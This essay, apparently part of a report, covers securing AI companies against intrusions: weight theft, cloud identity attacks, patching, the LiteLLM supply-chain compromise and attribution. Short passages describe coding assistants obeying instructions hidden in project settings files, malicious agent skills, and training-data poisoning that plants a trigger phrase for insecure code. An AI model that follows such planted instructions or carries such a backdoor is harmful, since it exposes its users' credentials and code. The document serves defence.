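eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a recent example of the cost. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause had more to do with containing the model than with keeping out thieves, but many of the same measures serve both purposes.

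Supporters reply that only a few models need the strictest protection and much research can continue outside the enclaves. Common rules for all leading American companies would reduce the competitive penalty between them, but wouldn't help if the less careful rival is Chinese.

Another objection is that the weights may be the wrong thing to guard. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) count 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model. Limiting outgoing data doesn't prevent this kind of theft, because someone can pass on a technique in a brief conversation. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the top two of their five security levels, companies might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication, which would drive away many researchers.

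Unlike stolen ideas, stolen weights save a thief the cost of training, which reports cited by RAND put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. The weights are more valuable to a state that wants to use a model immediately, perhaps for hacking, but the ideas may well be worth more to a Chinese company that wants to build its own models for the next five years. An AI company therefore needs some protection for both, but it can guard the weights more thoroughly than the ideas without disrupting everyone's work.

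Open-weight models make stealing weights less valuable. The best of them are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months, so a thief might risk an operation for something that would soon be free. Those months could still matter a lot if a new model were much better at hacking or AI research. The short lead also means that security need not last forever. If open models catch up in six months, a limit that delays the theft by 200 days provides most of the protection needed.

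Distillation is a cheaper way than stealing weights to get some of a model's abilities, and SL5 would do little to stop a customer from collecting the model's answers for this purpose. RAND argues that strength against one kind of attack never makes up for weakness against another, so a company has to deal with both. This is true, but it doesn't help a company decide which defence to spend more on first.

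For a model that is already on sale to the public, better detection of distillation may well be more useful than yet another layer of defence around the weights. Attackers can't distil an unreleased model they have no way to query, so theft is the main route left. Unreleased models are also the easiest to isolate, because they serve no customers. It makes sense to apply the most expensive measures to them first, and to bring the machines that serve the public up to SL4 in the meantime.

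## Protecting cloud accounts, suppliers and AI pipelines

In the Chinese intrusions on the public record, the intruders mostly relied on passwords, suppliers' access, stolen tokens and unpatched software. Guarded buildings and special chips would have done little against most of these intrusions. An AI company that spends heavily on protecting its model weights can still lose its code, research notes and customers' data to similar attacks.

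### What would have stopped each method

For each method in the earlier cases, the table gives a measure that would probably have stopped it and another that might have revealed it.

| Method | Who used it | What would probably have stopped it | What might have revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reused passwords | UNC6508 | A passkey or hardware key for every administrator | An alert when an administrator signs in from a new address |
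| Guessed passwords | Murky Panda | The same | Counting failed logins across all accounts together |
| Stolen session tokens | Warp Panda | Tokens tied to one device | An employee's session appearing on a server |
| Forged tokens | Storm-0558 | Signing keys kept in hardware and replaced often | Comparing the tokens in use with those issued |
| Supplier rights | Murky Panda | Narrow permissions that expire | An alert when anyone adds a secret to a program |
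| Old software left running | UNC6508 (suspected) | Deleting old versions after an upgrade | Scanning the company's own servers for them |
| Hidden access in virtual servers | Warp Panda | Letting only a few machines reach vCenter, and blocking its internet access | An alert when anyone clones a domain controller |
| Altered mail rules | UNC6508 | A second person's approval for new rules | An alert for any rule that copies mail outside |

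These measures are easier to choose in hindsight. Investigators also never established how some of the intruders first got in, so the table probably omits some methods that mattered.

### Sign-in that resists phishing

An ordinary second factor is a code that an employee reads from a phone and types in. A fake login page can ask for the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds. A passkey or hardware security key prevents this. The device creates a separate pair of cryptographic keys for each website and never reveals the private key. At login, it signs a random challenge from the site together with the site's address, so a signature made for a fake address doesn't work on the real site.

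Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) attributes 83% of the major cloud incidents that Mandiant investigated in the second half of 2025 to identity problems, such as stolen credentials and tokens. Whitsell and colleagues recommend phishing-resistant sign-in, especially for administrators. With it in place, UNC6508 could not have signed in using only the administrator's password it stole.

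Attackers can use device code phishing to get into accounts even when employees sign in with passkeys. Televisions and other devices without a keyboard often display a short code, which the user enters on a computer to connect the device to an account. The attacker requests such a code and persuades an employee to enter it on Microsoft's genuine login page. Once the employee signs in, Microsoft issues a token to the attacker's machine. CrowdStrike saw monthly attempts rise fifteenfold in six months. Companies that don't need device code sign-in can block it.

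An intruder can also register a second factor of their own, as Warp Panda did. In February 2026 CrowdStrike caught a criminal group, Cordial Spider, doing this four minutes after it had tricked an employee over the phone. The customer removed the group's device after 16 minutes and ended its sessions after 19, before it had taken any data. But another criminal group, Snarky Spider, once went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, too fast for an alert that waits for a person to respond. It is safer to require an existing passkey before the system accepts a new one.

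Attackers will call the help desk pretending to be employees who have lost their passkeys. Google Cloud suggests that help-desk staff check the caller's face on a video call or get a manager's approval. Approval is probably better, because faking a face on video is now fairly easy.

### Tokens and keys that can't be copied

Thieves want session tokens because a token normally works on any machine. With Google's remedy, Device Bound Session Credentials, the browser creates a key pair when the employee signs in and keeps the private key in a security chip in the laptop. The website issues short-lived tokens, and the browser must use the private key to get each new one. A thief who copies a token can use it for minutes instead of weeks.

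Warp Panda replayed stolen tokens through the victims' own servers, so checking the internet address would not have stopped it. Checking for the laptop's key probably would have. The key check doesn't help if the malware is on the laptop, because the intruder can use the session from there. Whitsell and colleagues recommend the check for highly sensitive accounts on Windows devices, so it doesn't yet cover all accounts and devices.

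Microsoft now keeps its signing keys in hardware security modules, which give them much the same protection. An intruder has to stay inside the network to request each signature, and each request can leave a record. AI companies should also keep their own signing keys in such modules, including those that approve code for the machines holding the weights.

### Reviewing what suppliers can do

Passkeys don't protect accounts used by a supplier's software, which signs in with a secret such as an access token. Attackers abused a trusted relationship with another company in 21% of the incidents in Google Cloud's figures. One group, UNC6395, stole access tokens belonging to Salesloft Drift, a sales chat application, and used them to export data in bulk from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. The requests came from an application the customers had approved.

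A customer can't protect its supplier's secrets, but it can limit what someone who steals them can reach. It should list every outside program and reseller with access, remove those it no longer uses, and check what access the rest need. A bookkeeping service needs to read the mailbox that receives invoices, but not the chief scientist's email. The customer should be most suspicious of permission to read every mailbox, since both Murky Panda and the BRICKSTORM intruders exploited it. A reseller can do most of its work without permanent administrative rights, and can request temporary rights for a few hours when something breaks.

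Some risk will remain, because a supplier whose product searches a company's entire code has to be able to read that code, and anyone who breaks into the supplier can read it too. The company can only watch for unusual behaviour, such as the product downloading far more than usual, and be ready to disable the product quickly.

### Logs that cover the whole intrusion

Vought (2026), the director of the White House budget office, set new rules for keeping logs at US civilian agencies in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. Agencies must keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use a searchable log immediately, but they may first have to get a retrievable one out of an archive.

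A year of logs is too short to cover the intrusions in the earlier sections. If an agency discovered a 393-day intrusion (the average for BRICKSTORM) on its last day, it would already have deleted the logs from the first 28 days, which are the most likely to show how the intruders got in. UNC6508 was active at the university for about 26 months, so a year of logs would not have covered the first 14 months.

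The memo also seems inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its appendix of minimum requirements says six months, but the "Advanced" level that agencies must reach requires only three. The six-month requirement appears at the next level up, which has no deadline.

Vought replaced a 2021 rule because keeping vast quantities of logs had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. This is a fair complaint about records of all network traffic, but the most useful logs are small. A company with 5,000 employees who each generate 200 sign-in and file-access records a day, at a kilobyte each, would accumulate about 1.1 terabytes in three years, which is cheap to store. An AI company could keep its records of sign-ins, administrators' changes and access to model weights for three years, and delete bulkier logs much sooner.

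An intruder who controls vCenter or an administrator account can often delete the records of what they did, so each system should also send its logs immediately to a separate account that its own administrators can't alter. Vought requires agencies at the "Advanced" level to hash their logs regularly, which would reveal later changes. The highest level also requires two approvals before anyone disposes of old logs.

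A person or program then has to read the logs. When UNC6508 created its "Patroit" rule, the mail system's audit log should have recorded the change. Administrators rarely add rules that copy mail to an outside address, so an alert for new rules of this kind would have produced few false alarms.

### Patching within hours

A company has to deal with software flaws as well as identity problems, because better account security doesn't stop an attacker who can run commands on a server without signing in. In late 2025, flaws in software that customers had installed accounted for 44.5% of break-ins on Google Cloud's platform, up from 2.9% six months earlier. In Mandiant's cloud cases, where identity problems dominated, the figure was 2%. The two figures cover different sets of incidents, and Google Cloud's includes many attacks by criminals looking for computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

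Researchers often publish exploit code, which is a working demonstration of how to attack a flaw. CrowdStrike found that where such code was public, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. The patch may have been available weeks before the code, giving companies time to prepare.

Defenders sometimes have almost no time to patch. On 3 December 2025 developers disclosed and patched React2Shell, a flaw that let anyone run commands on servers using a popular website-building tool. Within a day, several working exploits were public and two China-nexus groups, Vault Panda and Genesis Panda, were already attacking. Genesis Panda ran a script that looked for cloud credentials at at least one victim. CrowdStrike examined more than 800 leads at more than 80 victims in four days.

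Early counts of exploitation can be misleading, however. In the first day after an exploit for CopyFail, a Linux flaw, was released in April 2026, about 94% of the activity CrowdStrike saw was people testing the public code. CrowdStrike doesn't explain whether the 88% excludes such tests. Even so, monthly patching is too slow for internet-facing servers.

A new directive from CISA (2026) gives American civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, and takes full effect by 7 December 2026. The deadline applies when the affected system is exposed to the public and attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, can automate the attack, and can gain total control of the system, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Cloud providers that serve the government must adopt matching rules by the same date, according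 to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves them. CISA also encourages other organisations to do something similar, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports.

Wiley calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", yet they are too slow to have stopped the two Chinese groups, which attacked within one day. The three-day deadline also comes too late for the first victims, because it covers only flaws that attackers already exploit. The most valuable part of the directive may therefore be the requirement to check whether someone got in before the patch, since patching doesn't remove an intruder.

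Google Cloud recommends putting a temporary block in place within 24 hours and installing the full patch within 72. The block is usually a filter in front of the server that rejects requests resembling the exploit. Attackers can often rephrase a request to get past the filter, but the filter gives a company time to test the patch. The company can meet these deadlines only if it already knows which of its servers run the affected software and who is authorised to take them offline at night.

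### Devices at the edge of the network

Firewalls, routers and VPN gateways are harder to patch because taking one down can disconnect the whole office. The FBI and its partners warn that state hackers exploit devices whose makers no longer support them. Patching deadlines don't protect these devices from new flaws because no patches are released for them.

CISA has ordered US federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. Agencies have three months to list such devices and a year to replace those already out of support, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. That is a long time to leave a device exposed when attackers need only hours, though replacing hardware across a government takes time.

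Even a supported device can have an unknown flaw, so a company should assume that an attacker will eventually control one. Access from its VPN gateway to vCenter or the machines that hold the model weights should require a further sign-in. The gateway's management page should not be open to the internet.

### The forty minutes of LiteLLM

AI companies build their products from thousands of free software packages, which are also part of their supply chain. In March 2026, a criminal group that Google calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, claimed responsibility for compromising several of these packages.

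One was Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. Many companies run it automatically whenever their programmers change code. According to CrowdStrike, which calls the attackers Altered Spider, they moved the labels on Trivy's published versions to point to malicious code. Companies that requested a version by its label then ran a program that stole their credentials. They would have kept getting the genuine version if they had specified the code's hash instead.

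The theft then spread to LiteLLM, a package that lets software use many AI providers' models through one connection. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, which LiteLLM's developers used for security checks. On 24 March someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. They were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that the developers found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions.

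Forty minutes was enough for the LiteLLM attack to reach its victims, probably because many companies' systems download new versions automatically. One victim was Mercor, a start-up that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor said it was one of thousands of firms affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

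Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attack may have exposed how leading companies train their models. If so, the AI companies lost some of their most valuable research without an intruder entering their own networks. The weakness was in a free package that one of their contractors used.

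Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC6780 stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens and made money from them through ransomware and extortion groups. CrowdStrike saw attackers access victims' clouds within hours using credentials apparently stolen this way. In May, UNC6780 compromised more than 300 packages in one day.

### Updating quickly and slowly

Developers can protect themselves by pinning each package to an exact version and checking its hash. LiteLLM's official ready-made server image was built this way and was unaffected. Waiting a few days before installing new versions would also have avoided the malicious ones, which PyPI withdrew within the hour.

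But this conflicts with patching within hours, since a company that waits a week for every update would have been exposed to React2Shell for a week. The best compromise is probably to delay routine updates and have someone approve each urgent security fix after confirming that it comes from the real developers. This takes more work than applying one rule to every update, and people will sometimes choose wrongly.

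The machines that build software should also have fewer privileges, because they often hold keys to everything the company runs. A machine that only publishes a website, for example, should not be able to create administrators. Many companies have replaced permanent keys with temporary ones, which the cloud provider issues when it recognises the build service. This is safer, but Google Cloud describes attackers who abused such an arrangement and, with help from a language model, went from a developer's computer to full control of the victim's cloud in under 72 hours.

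### API keys

LiteLLM's users often give it keys for several AI providers, so one theft can expose them all. The keys are easy to steal because programmers tend to paste them into code, and they often remain valid for years. In late 2025 an intruder entered one company's cloud with Amazon access keys that had probably leaked in 2022. Replacing the keys once a year would have prevented the intrusion.

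Each application should have its own key, stored in a secrets manager and limited to the models and addresses it needs. The company can then cancel one key without stopping the other applications. The company should also limit spending. In the May 2026 case of stolen AI access, the intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service slowed them down.

That intruder first got an error because the victim had not completed a form required for using the models. The stolen identity had administrative rights, so the intruder probably filled in the form. Narrower rights would have made the stolen identity much less useful.

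### Coding assistants and files from strangers

Programmers increasingly use tools that can run commands as well as write code. The North Korean group Famous Chollima exploited this ability in its attacks on cryptocurrency companies. It hid instructions in the settings files of projects that looked genuine, and the tool ran those instructions without the developer starting the program or approving anything.

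Add-ons for AI agents carry a similar risk. In February 2026 researchers found malicious "skills" for OpenClaw, an agent that can have extensive access to its user's computer. OpenClaw's marketplace now scans every skill before users can install it. Scanning will catch some malicious skills, but a skill that looks harmless can still handle passwords carelessly.

Having the assistant ask for approval before each command helps until the developer gets used to clicking "yes". It is more reliable to open unfamiliar projects in a separate virtual machine with no passwords or keys on it. Even if the assistant then follows malicious instructions in a file, there is little to steal. Developers who work on a model's training code have the most to lose, so they should probably do this by default.

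### Tampering with training data

An intruder who can change training data can do harm without stealing anything. For example, they could add examples that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and the model might behave normally in every test that lacks the phrase. As far as anyone has reported, none of the Chinese groups in the earlier sections did this.

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from three allied countries published guidance on keeping AI data trustworthy and safe from tampering, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) summarises. A basic protection is to record each file's source and hash. Large collections of training data are often just lists of web addresses, and someone who buys an expired domain can replace the files there. The change can be detected because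 the new file's hash won't match the recorded one.

A hash can't show that a document was trustworthy in the first place, so a company also has to know its sources. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends "know your supplier" checks and argues that existing security practices can address much of the problem. That seems right for theft and changes to stored files, but less convincing for a malicious page that a company collects from the public web along with billions of others, because it has no supplier to check.

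Guidance from March 2026 covers more of the pipeline. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) names partners including the NSA and agencies from Britain, Japan and South Korea. The guidance is meant to help buyers decide what to ask their vendors. After the Mercor breach, an AI company might start by asking its data suppliers which packages they update automatically and who can edit the data before delivery.

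### Whether it matters who the attacker is

Many security staff would say that attribution is a distraction. Criminals and Chinese groups exploited React2Shell in the same week, and the same patch stopped them all. Device code phishing spread from state hackers, including Russia's Cozy Bear, to criminals, who can now buy it as a service. UNC6780 is a criminal group, but its methods would work equally well for espionage. A company that prepared only for China would also neglect the attackers it is most likely to face.

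Attribution is also slow and sometimes wrong. Google published its findings on UNC6508 seven months after the last known activity at the university. A company that has just found an intruder needs to act that day, when its best clue to the intruder's identity may be an IP address in an obfuscation network.

This argument is strong for keeping attackers out but weaker once one is inside. After exploiting React2Shell, some criminals installed cryptocurrency miners or ransomware, which a victim notices fairly soon. Vault Panda instead installed a backdoor disguised as an ordinary Linux program. If the company suspects a spy, it should check the mailboxes of people who work on China and any code that might reveal new flaws. It should also expect the intruder to come back, perhaps through dormant malware like that in the BRICKSTORM case.

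Knowing the attacker occasionally also changes prevention. Between March and May 2026, CrowdStrike found that the Chinese group Overcast Panda had been installing malware on visitors' laptops in China, apparently while the owners were at dinner. At a conference in Hainan, someone restarted laptops belonging to an American agricultural company's staff, probably from a USB drive, which bypassed the operating system and its security software. Few companies would plan for someone tampering with laptops in hotel rooms without knowing that a group does this. CrowdStrike recommends requiring a password before the laptop starts, using full encryption, and leaving proprietary research at home. It suggests these precautions for any trip, but a company unwilling to take them every time could sensibly start with trips to China.

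A company also has more reason to call the government if it suspects a state is behind an attack. The FBI or CISA may recognise the attacker's servers, know of other victims or have intelligence that the company couldn't collect itself. Vought requires federal agencies to hand over logs on request after a "known or suspected" compromise, so agencies don't have to identify the attacker first. Private companies would also do well to call before they know who attacked them.

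Defenders can take these measures without much certainty about who the attacker is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough clean-up costs $2 million more than a basic one, and that missing a spy's hidden access would cost $50 million. If the thorough clean-up reliably finds that access, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of a spy is above 4%. The example suggests that a defender can act on evidence far too weak for a public accusation, let alone a conviction.

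An attribution can link an intrusion to a known cluster of activity, a country, and an agency or person. The link to a cluster is usually the most useful to a defender, because the company can then look for everything else that cluster is known to do, whatever country it comes from. Knowing the country helps to predict what the intruders want and how long they will keep trying. The agency or person matters mainly to prosecutors and diplomats, but it also matters to the company if the intruder was a contractor like i-Soon, because the stolen data may have had several buyers, possibly including a competitor.
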